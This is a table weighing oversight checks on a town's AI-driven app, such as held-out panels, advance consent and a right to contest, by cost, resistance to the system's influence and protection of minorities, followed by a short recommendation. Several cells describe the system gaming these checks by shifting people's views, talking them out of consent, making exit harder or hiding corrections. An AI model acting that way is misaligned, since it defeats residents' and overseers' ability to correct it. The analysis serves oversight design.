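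| Check | Cost | Can the system influence the result? | Does it protect atypical minorities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later endorsement | Low | Yes, by changing people's views | Only if someone follows up each objection |
| Limits on preference change | High, because it needs a comparison group | Less, if outsiders do the measuring | Not if it uses averages |
| Advance consent | Low | Yes, before people consent or by persuading them to cancel | Yes, if each person decides for herself |
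| Opting out and leaving | Low for the town, sometimes high for the person | Yes, by making it harder or less appealing | Yes, if leaving is easy |
| Held-out panel | High | Partly, if members use the system | Only if it includes them and someone examines each error |
| Test of the model against orders | Low | Partly, by influencing what people order | Partly, if it runs for each person |
| Democratic authorisation | High | Yes, if it shapes what voters see or want | Not by majority vote alone |
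| Right to contest | Moderate for each case | Partly, by hiding corrections or discouraging appeals | Yes, if they know about the correction and can appeal |

A town that could afford only two of these checks might choose a panel and a right of appeal. The panel could find that the app had misjudged residents who never complained, and a shift worker who wasn't drawn for the panel could still appeal.
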